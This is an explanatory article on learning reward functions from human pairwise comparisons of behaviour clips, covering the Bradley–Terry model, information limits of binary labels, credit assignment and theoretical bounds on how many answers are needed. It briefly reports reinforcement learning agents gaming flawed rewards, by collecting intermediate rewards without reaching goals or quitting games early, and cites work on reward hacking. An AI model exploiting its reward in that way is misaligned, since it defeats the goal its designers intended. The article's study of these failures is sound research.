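# How many human comparisons it takes to learn a reward function, and why yes-or-no labels become costly

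## How a reward function is learned from comparisons of short clips

Learning from comparisons teaches a computer program a goal by having a person watch two clips of its behaviour at a time and say which is better. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It is called preference-based reinforcement learning or, more broadly, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The human labour makes it expensive, because each comparison takes only a few seconds but a task can need hundreds or many thousands of them.

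The agent is the system that acts, such as a program steering a simulated robot. At each step it receives an observation, such as the angles of the robot's joints or the picture on a game screen, and responds with an action. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, now usually a neural network. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions as the agent runs. A reward function gives each step a number, and training adjusts the policy to make the total as large as possible.

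A programmer ordinarily writes the reward function, and in a video game the score may be enough. A backflip is harder, as OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) shows with a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for it by hand. Their formula multiplies a measure of backward roll by one plus three small bonuses: 0.3 times the robot's height, 0.1 times a term that combines motor commands with velocities, and 0.05 times a measure of backward sliding. The robot learned to flip, but less elegantly than one trained only on about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. This was not a controlled test, since the researchers wrote the formula, gave the feedback and judged the elegance themselves. Still, almost anyone can tell a good backflip from a bad one, which is much easier than working out in advance how much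 height should count.

Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in the body of a one-legged machine, so the agent can't learn this task from demonstrations. A badly written reward function can cause worse problems than clumsy flips. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

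Researchers used comparisons to train agents before the backflip experiment. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had an agent present whole trajectories and ask whether each one beat the best so far. A couple of dozen answers were enough on two small problems. In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, asked instead about pairs of short snippets that start from the same situation. Both sets of experiments used a program in place of the human expert. The method later became a standard part of training language models, where a person picks the better of two written answers and developers fit a reward function to the choices, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes.

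### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out a loop for learning from clips of behaviour, and later work has largely kept it. The loop maintains two neural networks: the agent's policy and a reward model, which is the learned estimate of the reward function.

The agent acts using its current policy, which is random at first, and the software stores its trajectories and cuts clips from them. Each clip lasts one to two seconds, which is 25 steps in the Atari games and 15 to 60 steps in the simulated robot tasks. The software then selects pairs of clips to show. It can't show every pair, since even 1,000 clips make 499,500 possible pairs, so someone has to decide how many to show and set a rule for choosing them.

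A person watches the two clips and presses one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, or can't tell. The team hired contractors to make most of these comparisons and gave them short instructions for each task. The full instruction for the robot called Cheetah was that it should move to the right as fast as possible. For the Atari games, the contractors had to play the game themselves for five minutes before judging any clips.

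The software stores each pair of clips with two weights, μ(1) and μ(2), that record the person's answer. The weights are 1 and 0 if the person preferred the first clip, 0 and 1 if they preferred the second, and one half each for a tie. If the person answers "can't tell", the software leaves the pair out, so the answer takes the person's time but gives the reward model no training data. It is still better than a guess. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), an algorithm looked for the pairs on which its reward models' predictions differed most. The two clips often looked identical to the people judging them, and the researchers added a button for skipping.

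Next the software refits the reward model to the answers collected so far, and the agent continues training, with the reward model supplying a number at every step in place of a game's score. Most reinforcement learning algorithms can train on such a number, but the goal shifts each time the reward model changes. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and had worked with changing rewards before. As the policy improves, the agent behaves in new ways, which provides new clips for the person to compare. These steps all run at the same time, so the agent keeps training while the person decides.

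People keep comparing clips throughout training because collecting all the comparisons at the start can fail. When Christiano and colleagues tried this with the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback* that once the comparisons stop, the agent continues exploring and reaches situations that no person has judged. The reward model's predictions there are extrapolations, and where they are too high, training steers the agent towards the overrated situations.

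*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) still uses much the same loop, alternating between updating the reward model and updating the policy, but a vision-language model, an AI system that handles both images and text, gives the answers. Other methods avoid the reward model. For example, *SP3O* (2026) uses preferences between clips to estimate the difference in total reward between the two clips, and adjusts the policy directly from those estimates.

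### From answers to rewards

The person never gives a number, yet the reward model has to produce one for every step. What connects the two is an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Add up the reward model's numbers over all the steps of the first clip and call the total $R_1$. Do the same for the second clip and call it $R_2$. The predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is then

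$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

The predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of that clip's total, divided by the sum of e raised to each clip's total. The second form of the formula shows that only the difference between the totals matters. With equal totals, the prediction is 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

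Fitting the reward model means finding the step rewards that make the actual answers as unsurprising as possible. The measure of surprise is the cross-entropy loss, a sum over all the stored answers:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\, \mu(1) \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu(2) \log P(2 \succ 1) \,\big]$$

When the person clearly prefers one clip, one of the two terms in the loss is zero. The loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's choice.

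If the reward model's numbers add up to 3 for the first clip and 2 for the second, the formula predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers the first. If the person does, the pair adds −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss. If they prefer the second, it adds −log 0.27, or 1.31. A tie adds the average of the two, 0.81. The computer then changes the reward model slightly to lower the loss. The size of the gradient with respect to the gap between the totals equals the prediction error, which is the difference between 0.73 and the person's answer, counted as 1 for the first clip, 0 for the second and 0.5 for a tie. Choosing the first clip widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.27, choosing the second narrows it with 0.73, and a tie narrows it with 0.23. An answer that the reward model already predicts with near certainty hardly changes the model.

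Using the formula means assuming that people judge a clip only by the reward collected in it. Suppose the clip worth 2 shows an agent that starts in a hopeless position and acts as well as it can, while the clip worth 3 shows one that starts in an excellent position and wastes most of its advantage. The formula gives a 73% chance that a person will prefer the second clip, but a person might well pick the first. A rival model uses regret, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible from its starting point. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that the regret model described people's choices better than summed reward did, but it leaves deep learning, the setting of the 2017 loop, to later work.

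According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the two models agree when both clips start in the same situation and run to the end of the task, and chance plays no part in what follows an action. Clips in the 2017 loop generally start in different situations and last a second or two, so the choice of model can matter. The contractors are told not to worry about how the agent got into its situation and to "just focus on what happens in the clip itself", which is close to asking them to behave as the formula assumes.

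People also sometimes press the wrong button. The plain formula gives a mistake on an obvious pair almost no probability, so one such mistake adds a lot to the loss. If the totals are 10 apart, a wrong answer adds 10, about as much as 32 correct answers on pairs like the one above. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The prediction becomes 0.9 times the formula's value plus 0.05, so it always stays between 5% and 95%. The 73% in the example drops to 71%, and the wrong answer on the obvious pair adds 3.0 instead of 10. They reasoned that human judges have a constant rate of error, which doesn't fall to zero even when the difference between the clips is very large. The 10% was their choice, and a team with more careful or more tired labellers might want a different value.

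As another safeguard, Christiano and colleagues fit an ensemble of reward models, three in most of their experiments. Each model trains on its own random sample of the stored answers. The software draws as many answers as there are in the store, putting each back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and about 37% do not appear at all. The software uses the missing answers to test whether that model has merely memorised its data. Before averaging the models' outputs, it puts them on a common scale, because comparisons do not fix the zero point. Adding 5 to the reward of every step would raise both clips' totals equally and leave every prediction unchanged. Averaging reduces the effect of any one model's quirks. Christiano and colleagues also used disagreement among the models to decide which pairs to ask about next, since disagreement on a pair suggests that the answers so far have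 settled little about it.

### Counting answers and counting steps

Feedback complexity is the number of human answers needed to learn a reward function good enough for the task. Sample complexity is the number of steps the agent must take in its environment. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) make the same distinction in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, but they call the number of human answers "query complexity".

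Both numbers are hard to interpret without a definition of "good enough". Theorists usually ask for a policy whose expected total reward is within a small margin ε of the best achievable. Experimenters tend to compare the agent with one trained on the true reward function or, if no true reward function exists, judge the agent by watching videos of its behavior.

A person has to judge only a small part of the agent's experience, because the reward model can score the rest. For the backflip, the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The person saw at most 900 pairs of clips of a second and a half each, which is 45 minutes of footage or about 1% of the total. Without the reward model, somebody would have had to judge all 70 hours. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of problems, the number of answers needed grows with how hard the reward function is to learn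 and need not grow with the number of steps the agent takes. Their procedure requires a person's answer only when the reward functions that still fit the earlier answers disagree about a new trajectory.

Whoever runs the computers pays for the agent's steps, which are cheap in simulation, and whoever employs the people who compare clips pays for their time. Christiano and colleagues estimated both costs for one Atari game at 2017 rates. A day of computing cost about 25 dollars, and 5,000 answers cost about 36 dollars, or five hours of work at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were so close, they saw diminishing returns in cutting the number of answers further. Leike and colleagues, who belonged to the same team, wrote that the several hundred to several thousand pairs needed per task would have to come down before the method could suit real-world problems. Both judgements can be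 right, because the first assumes unskilled labour and a game in which anyone can learn to tell good play from bad in five minutes. It would not apply to a task that only a surgeon can judge.

The literature uses "sample complexity" loosely, sometimes for the number of human answers and sometimes for the number of simulated steps. When Christiano and colleagues write of diminishing returns on "sample-complexity improvements", they mean human answers. Akrour and colleagues counted answers as "expert sample complexity", and *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a "sample complexity of human feedback" alongside a separate count of trajectories. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, distinguish the two by aiming for a method that is both "sample- and feedback-efficient". A planner who reads that a method has low sample complexity should check which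 number it reduces, since a method can save millions of simulated steps and still need just as many human answers.

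## What one binary answer tells the learner, and what it leaves out

Learning a reward function takes many answers partly because each answer carries little information. Information is measured in bits, and the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. A person who can only pick the left or the right clip gives at most one bit per comparison, and usually less.

### The one-bit limit

The learner is the software that fits the reward model. Let p be the chance, according to its current prediction, that the person picks the first clip. The learner's uncertainty about the answer, in bits, is then

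$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

The uncertainty in a yes-or-no answer is 1 bit when the probability p of a yes is 50%, and it drops to 0 as the answer becomes certain. The answer can't remove more uncertainty than this, so it gives the learner at most one bit.

Part of that uncertainty has nothing to do with the reward function. The person may misjudge the clips or press the wrong button, and a slip of that kind teaches the learner nothing about the goal. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, a method for choosing which clips to show, subtract this part. What remains is the information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward function from one answer:

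$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid r)\big]$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty when answering. The learner calculates it by working out how unsure a person would be about this pair under each reward function r that might be the true one, then averaging the results.

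Suppose half of the remaining candidate reward functions favour the left clip and half favour the right, and the person always picks the better clip. The learner's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit and the person's is 0, so the answer gives the learner 1 bit of information and rules out half of the candidates.

Suppose the same person picks the wrong clip 10% of the time. The learner's uncertainty about the answer is still 1 bit, but the person's errors account for H(0.1), or 0.47 bits, of it. That leaves 0.53 bits of information about which clip they prefer. Nearly half the information is lost even though nine in ten answers are right, because the learner doesn't know which answers are wrong.

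In the third case, the learner can already predict the answer with 95% confidence. Its uncertainty is H(0.05), so the answer gives at most 0.29 bits of information, even if the person never makes a mistake.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, people are wrong 5% of the time even on clear pairs, which lowers the most information one answer can give from 1 bit to 0.71 bits. Comparing two identical clips gives the learner no information, because the person's choice is random and would be just as hard to predict if the learner already knew the reward function.

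Ten perfect answers to evenly balanced pairs can identify one reward function among 1,024. If each answer provides only 0.53 bits, it takes at least 19 answers on average. The 900 answers used to train the backflip provided at most 900 bits if the person picked a winner every time, about as much data as 112 characters of plain text.

### One label for a whole clip

Suppose one clip shows Hopper tipping backwards and landing on its head, while the other shows it toppling forwards. The person picks the first, and the software stores a 1 and a 0, just as it would if a clean backflip had beaten a motionless robot. The person also knows that both attempts were bad, that the first was only slightly better, and that the difference was the direction of the roll, which was decided at take-off. The label records none of this, though richer kinds of answer can recover some of it.

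A binary answer doesn't identify which moments in a clip mattered, and this omission causes the most trouble in training. Researchers call it the credit assignment problem. One label covers 15 to 60 steps in each clip, depending on the robot, and perhaps only two or three of them mattered. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the clip's total reward. If a five-step clip is worth 5, its steps could be worth 1 each, or 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0, or 3, 3, 3, −2 and −2. All three versions predict the same answers and have the same loss. But the agent trains on the reward for each step, so the second version rewards only the third action, while the last version penalises the final two.

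In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) treat this as a mismatch between fitting the learned scores on whole clips and using them one step at a time. Their method keeps working with whole clips by giving every action in a clip the same training weight, which depends on the clip's total score. It beat established methods on simulated robot tasks. The comparisons in these tests came from a scripted labeller, a program that answers using a known measure of quality, rather than from people.

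When the reward function is fitted, one answer by default raises the reward of every step in the preferred clip by the same amount and lowers the reward of every step in the other clip. *Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the case where no combination of situation and action occurs twice in the data and rewards must lie between −1 and 1. The best-fitting rewards are then +1 for every step of each preferred clip, even a stumble in the middle, and −1 for every step of each rejected clip.

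One binary answer doesn't tell the learner which steps made a clip lose, so it needs many human answers to work that out. Stumbles, for example, appear more often in losing clips than in winning ones. Because a reward model has to give similar rewards to similar steps, the reward it predicts for a stumble falls over many labels.

How much the problem matters depends on the task. Xu and colleagues trained agents directly on the crude +1 and −1 labels, and in many cases these agents did about as well as agents trained on the true rewards. But the experiments used D4RL, a standard collection of datasets on which agents can score well even with incorrect rewards. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) chose not to test on D4RL for that reason in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

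Gao and colleagues used simulated robot-arm tasks. When an ordinary reward model scored clips of the arm closing a box, its rewards were almost flat from start to finish, unlike the true reward. The arm succeeded 1.6% of the time with 100 labels and 2.0% with 200. They then added a single expert demonstration and gave more weight in each clip's total to the steps that resembled it. Success rose to 46.8% with 100 labels. The demonstration carries information about the task that the labels don't, so the gain doesn't measure the credit problem alone. On a lever-pulling task, the arm already succeeded 98% of the time with the ordinary model, so there was almost no room for improvement.

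The loss pushes the two totals apart less as the preferred clip's lead grows, with the push falling from 0.5 at equal totals to 0.02 at a lead of 4. Their explanation for the flat rewards, that the push stops once the preferred clip is ahead, is therefore a little too strong. Still, nothing in the loss requires the lead to come from the right steps.

Spreading credit can help. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots using 1,400 answers from a scripted labeller, and these robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model had learned to reward whatever usually comes before success, which gives the agent feedback earlier.

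Shorter clips would shrink the credit problem, and single-step clips would remove it. But when Christiano and colleagues tried single steps on the robot tasks, they found that matching their results would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. People also needed a while to understand very short clips, whereas beyond a certain length, the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. The team chose the shortest length at which the time was proportional.

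*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compared whole trajectories instead of short clips, because summed reward describes human judgements of short clips poorly. This made credit assignment harder, which the researchers suspect caused the noise in their results.

### What no number of comparisons settles

More labels gradually sort out credit within a clip. Other gaps stay open however many labels people give. One is the zero point of the rewards, since a constant c added to every step cancels when both clips have N steps:

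$$(R_1 + Nc) - (R_2 + Nc) = R_1 - R_2$$

Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine the constant c. If the clips had different lengths, N₁ and N₂, the difference would shift by c(N₁ − N₂), and comparisons could in principle determine c. People would then have to judge how much an extra second of behaviour is worth.

For many tasks this doesn't matter. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, the constant adds the same amount to every trajectory, so the best policy doesn't change. It matters when the agent's behaviour affects how long the episode lasts. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of a grid in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Reaching the goal in 10 steps scores −10 and wandering for 100 steps scores −100, so the agent should get there quickly. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes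 these scores to +10 and +100, and the best policy becomes avoiding the goal forever. Yet the two reward functions predict the same answer to every comparison of equal-length clips.

The researchers encountered this problem in their own grid-world experiments, where reward learning from summed reward failed catastrophically with both human and simulated answers until they added a stopgap. Christiano and colleagues avoided it by making all episodes the same length. When a robot fell over, the episode continued and the robot received a penalty, which it had to learn about. They gave a different reason for this change, that an episode's ending reveals information about the task. They also shifted the learned rewards to average zero, which is harmless when all episodes have the same length. In a task that ends on success, the same shift would determine part of the goal without any human input.

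The scale of the rewards is harder to estimate than their order. If a person always picks the clip with the higher total reward, doubling every reward doesn't change their answers. It does change the probabilities predicted by the Bradley–Terry formula. A clip that leads by 1 has a 73% chance of being picked, and doubling the lead to 2 raises that to 88%. The learner can therefore infer the scale only from how often people answer inconsistently. If they never do, increasing the scale always improves the fit, so no finite scale fits best.

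Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which policy is best, so the learner can do without their overall scale. It may need their proportions, though, when the agent has to weigh a risk against a gain. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives another example, in which a safe action always earns 0 and a risky one has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. If the win is 11, the risky action earns +0.5 on average and the agent should take it, but if the win is 9, it earns −0.5 on average and the agent should not. In both cases, a perfectly reliable person who judges each clip by its outcome prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, so the learner can't work out which action is right from any number of such answers.

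People's errors can help the learner work out how much better one clip is than another. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied what unlimited data can reveal about a reward function. "Partial identifiability" means that even with unlimited data, several reward functions fit equally well. They proved that if people err exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur. If people never err, the learner gets only the order of the clips, not the size of the differences. The first result is consistent with the cancelling constant because it allows comparisons between clips of any length, even between a single step and an empty clip. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of restricting clip length as an open question.

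They also warn that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the errors and on infinite data. In the gamble, for example, with rewards on the scale given, people would choose the safe result over the win about once in 60,000 answers if the win is worth 11, and once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. If people were much less consistent, so that the same rewards counted for a tenth as much in the formula, they would choose the win 75% of the time if it is worth 11 and 71% if it is worth 9. Telling those two rates apart with 95% reliability would take roughly 1,400 answers to that one question, even if the learner already knew the scale.

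Asking about the gamble itself would take far fewer comparisons. One answer from a reliable person is enough to tell whether the chance of winning or losing is better than the safe option. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between such gambles determine the reward function up to changes that don't affect which policy is best. We can't ask this question directly with ordinary clips, since each shows only one outcome. People who judge by regret answer it anyway, because they prefer the clip with the better decision even when it turned out badly.

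Much of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. A reward model might give 2 points too many when the robot crouches and 2 too few when it stands up again. The rewards for those steps are wrong, but if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the total over a full trajectory is right and the best policy doesn't change. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most kinds of data used for reward learning are good enough for finding an optimal policy in a fixed environment. The notable exception is error-free comparisons, which are not enough when chance affects what happens.

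### What "equal" and "can't tell" add

Allowing ties as a third answer raises the limit on information per answer from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. In the 2017 method, a tie trains the reward model to bring its predicted totals for the two clips closer together, but it doesn't show whether the clips were equally good or equally bad. Ties were fairly common in some Atari games, where a scripted labeller often compared two clips in which nobody scored. Christiano and colleagues found that ties still gave the reward model significant information as long as there weren't too many.

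Bıyık and colleagues treat "about equal" as an answer with its own probability, which depends on the smallest difference a person can notice. They set that difference to 1 in their simulations. If the first clip's total reward is 1 higher than the second's, the person picks the first clip 50% of the time, says "about equal" 38% of the time and picks the wrong clip 12% of the time. Without the "about equal" option, the person would pick the wrong clip 27% of the time. The person says "about equal" 46% of the time when the totals are equal but only 4% of the time when they differ by 4, so this answer is fair evidence that the gap is small.

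The third option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning in simulations of four tasks. To find out why, the researchers reran the simulations and discarded the ties. Learning slowed in three of the four tasks, so the ties there were informative in themselves, beyond replacing wrong answers. The simulated people followed the same formula that the learner assumed, so the benefit may be smaller with real people.

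A "can't tell" answer adds nothing to the fit, because researchers usually drop the pair. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* also dropped these pairs from its human data, but noted that one could try to extract information from the answers. If people give this answer mostly in one kind of situation, such as a crowded game screen, the reward model gets few labels for that situation.

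### Why a comparison can still beat a score

A score from 1 to 100 could carry up to 6.6 bits, so asking for only one bit seems wasteful. One argument holds that scores can't be worse than comparisons, because anyone who has the scores can sort them to get the comparisons. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this argument in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven experiments on a website for paid online tasks. They gave each task to 100 people, chose at random who would compare and who would score, and then converted the scores into comparisons.

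| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time to compare | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
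| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The times are medians for a whole set of questions. The questions about taglines and search results have no right answer, so their "errors" are disagreements between people. Comparing did better every time. The argument fails because people don't compare two things by first scoring each one. People also differ in how generously they score, and one person's scoring can drift over a session, while a comparison needs no shared scale.

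Fewer errors per answer don't guarantee a better final estimate, because each comparison still carries less information. Shah and colleagues proved that with either method the error shrinks in proportion to the number of answers. Which method gives the more accurate estimate therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, not on how many answers or items there are. A follow-up, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), states the condition as a threshold on the ratio of the two noise levels.

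When the researchers estimated the true values from five people's answers, comparisons gave about half the squared error of scores for city distances (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of answer were about equally noisy, scores did very slightly better (0.350 against 0.358). They advise collecting a few answers of both kinds on items with known values and measuring the noise before choosing. A planner could do the same with clips from a task that has a known reward function.

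Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons for the same reason: people gave them much more consistently than scores, especially on the simulated robots. In another test, human consistency played no part because a program supplied the true total reward of each clip. The reward model learned to predict that number instead of the winner of a comparison. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though a true total contains far more information than one bit. The researchers attributed this to the wide variation in the size of rewards on these tasks, which makes the exact numbers hard to fit. On Atari they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, so this difficulty didn't arise. Results there differed a lot from game to game, and neither method was consistently better.

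The scores in that test contained no human error, so the robot results are strong evidence that extra bits help little if the learner can't use them. But the test used the scores in only one way, by minimising the squared error on the totals. A method that handles rewards of very different sizes better might learn more from the same scores.

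## How many comparisons the theory requires

Because an answer carries at most one bit, a learner needs some minimum number of answers. Suppose N reward functions are possible, and any two of them disagree on at least one comparison. After m answers, each of them "left" or "right", there are at most 2ᵐ different records of what the person chose. If 2ᵐ is smaller than N, at least two reward functions predict the same record, and the learner can't tell which is right. It therefore needs

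$$m \ge \log_2 N$$

A million candidates require at least 20 answers, and a billion require at least 30. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't lower this minimum. Whether a learner can get close to it depends on the questions available.

### Ranking items with known positions

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) applies this counting argument to ranking n items. If nothing is known about 100 items, any of 100! orders is possible. The base-2 logarithm of 100! is about 525, so a learner needs at least 525 comparisons.

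Known structure greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. Suppose each item has a known position in a space of d dimensions, and the person ranks the items by their distance from a point the learner doesn't know. In two dimensions, the items could be cafés on a map and the hidden point the person's home. Asking which of two cafés is nearer reveals which side of the line midway between them the home is on. The lines for all the pairs divide the map into cells, and every home within a cell gives the same ranking. The number of possible rankings is therefore the number of cells, which for n items grows like n to the power 2d. Taking the logarithm gives a minimum on the order of 2d·log₂ n comparisons. For 100 cafés there are about 12 million cells, so the minimum is 24 comparisons, although there are 4,950 pairs.

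When all the items lie on a single line, a learner can reach the minimum by halving the remaining possibilities with each question. In two or more dimensions this can fail, because some arrangements of n items contain a cell with n − 1 sides. Each side borders another ranking that differs in just one comparison, so the learner has to check every side separately. With 100 cafés, that could take 99 questions instead of 24.

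Jamieson and Nowak considered such arrangements atypical and studied the average case instead. Their algorithm takes the items in random order and submits a pair for comparison only if earlier answers don't determine the result. Once k items are ranked, the probability that a given comparison with the next item is still undetermined is roughly proportional to d/k². There are k such comparisons, so the next item requires about d/k questions, and the total for n items grows like d·log n. In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the minimum number of questions.

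Choosing pairs at random takes many more comparisons. A learner can identify a cell only if it has asked about the pairs that form the cell's sides, and every cell on the map has at least two sides. For 100 cafés, the chance of having drawn two particular pairs stays below one half until the learner has asked about 3,500 of the 4,950 pairs. Many of these extra comparisons are needed only because the ranking must be perfect, including the order of cafés that are almost equally far away. A reward model can often get the order of such near-ties wrong without doing harm.

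### A reward with ten known features

Suppose the reward of a clip is a weighted sum of d known features, such as speed, height and energy use, and only the weights are unknown. Error-free answers don't reveal the overall scale of the weights, so there are only d − 1 numbers to learn. Dividing the range of each into steps of size ε gives about (1/ε)ᵈ⁻¹ candidates, and the counting argument gives

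$$m \approx (d-1)\log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

With 10 features and a precision of 0.05, this is 9 × 4.32, or about 39 answers. If the person picks the wrong clip 10% of the time, each answer provides at most 0.53 bits, and the number rises to about 73. These figures and the other estimates below omit constant factors, so they are better for comparing methods than for setting a budget.

Well-chosen questions can come close to this number. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives an algorithm that repeatedly halves the range in one direction before moving on to the next. It needs about (d − 1)·log₂(√(d − 1)/2ε) error-free answers, which is 44 in the example. The square root accounts for small errors adding up across the nine directions.

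With pairs drawn at random, the number of comparisons needed is on the order of d/ε, or 200 in the example. Random pairs become less informative as the estimate improves, because the learner can already predict most of the answers. If it gets 5% of pairs wrong, only about one random pair in 20 can expose a mistake. Ge and colleagues derive this rate from a classical result on learning a dividing plane. Their version adds a term for the permitted chance of failure, which brings the number to about 260 when that chance is 5%.

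The precision ε means slightly different things in the two estimates. For chosen questions it is the error in the weights, and for random pairs it is the share of new pairs the learner gets wrong. If the differences between clips point equally often in every direction, that share is the angle between the estimated and true weights divided by 180 degrees, so a 5% share corresponds to an angle of 9 degrees. The two measures are then proportional, and switching between them changes only the constants.

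Choosing which pairs to compare helps only if the right clips are available. The halving algorithm works only if it can construct a pair with any given difference in features, but a robot may be unable to move fast while using almost no energy. Random pairs can also fail. If all the weights are positive and one clip in every pair is better on every feature, an error-free person always picks that clip. Ge and colleagues prove that no number of such answers reveals the weights.

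### How near-ties change the rates

The figure of 73 is based on the assumption that people are wrong equally often on every pair, but under the Bradley–Terry model they are wrong mostly on near-ties. If two clips' total rewards differ by a small gap g, a person picks the better clip with probability about 0.5 + g/4, and detecting that preference takes on the order of 1/g² answers. Learning the weights to within ε means detecting gaps of about that size, so the number of answers grows like 1/ε².

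Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved a guarantee with this rate in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023). As Ge and colleagues restate it, with d features and n answers, the error in the fitted weights is at most on the order of √(d/n). At that rate, reducing the error to 0.05 with 10 features takes about 4,000 answers. The guarantee covers error only in the directions in which the compared clips differ, so it is of little use if all the pairs are nearly identical. In a K-wise comparison, the person chooses among or ranks K options at once. A full ranking of four clips carries up to log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits.

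| Precision ε | Chosen pairs, no errors | Chosen pairs, 10% errors | Random pairs, no errors | Random pairs, Bradley–Terry errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 30 | 56 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 39 | 73 | 200 | 4,000 |
| 0.01 | 60 | 113 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

All entries are for 10 features. Halving ε adds 9 answers with chosen pairs and no errors, doubles the number of answers with random pairs and no errors, and quadruples it when errors follow the Bradley–Terry model.

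Even with chosen questions, the number of comparisons grows faster than in the first column, because questions that halve the candidates are often near-ties, which people often get wrong. Ge and colleagues deal with these errors by repeating each question and taking a majority vote. In the ten-feature example, their formula allows for pairs on which a person picks the better clip only 50.4% of the time, which would take about 57,600 repetitions per question. This case is extreme because their setup limits every reward to between 0 and 1, so the simulated person never picks the better clip more than 73% of the time. If the same rewards counted ten times as much in the person's choices, about 580 repetitions would be enough.

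Repeating a question also helps only if the errors are independent each time. Jamieson and Nowak point out that a single person may give the same wrong answer every time, in which case the exact ranking can't be recovered in general. They tested a version of their algorithm that takes votes over related pairs, using human judgements of how similar 100 sounds were. With the sounds placed in two dimensions, the algorithm queried 14.5% of the pairs, and its results differed from the human judgements on 31% of all pairs. The two-dimensional map, fitted to all the judgements, differed from them on 23%.

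If people's errors follow the Bradley–Terry curve, the error rate on a pair of clips also shows how much the clips differ in reward. The learner can then recover the weights even when one clip in every pair is better on every feature.

The number of comparisons needed depends on which pairs are compared. Ge and colleagues prove that the number of answers needed to predict people's true preferences with error at most ε can grow exponentially with 1/ε if the learner is given only near-ties. With well-spread pairs, the growth is polynomial.

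Some guarantees are far too loose to plan with. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) allows the same item to appear in several random pairs, as clips often do. Its theorem requires at least d/ε² items and about d/ε² comparisons per item. With 10 features and ε = 0.05, that is 4,000 items and 16 million comparisons, before constants and logarithms. Reusing clips can't make the problem that much harder, because a learner could use each clip only once and rely on the guarantee of about 4,000 answers. The number is large mainly because it is hard to prove results about overlapping pairs.

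### When the agent has to find the clips

The estimates so far take the clips as given. In full reinforcement learning, the agent must also explore an unknown environment to produce them.

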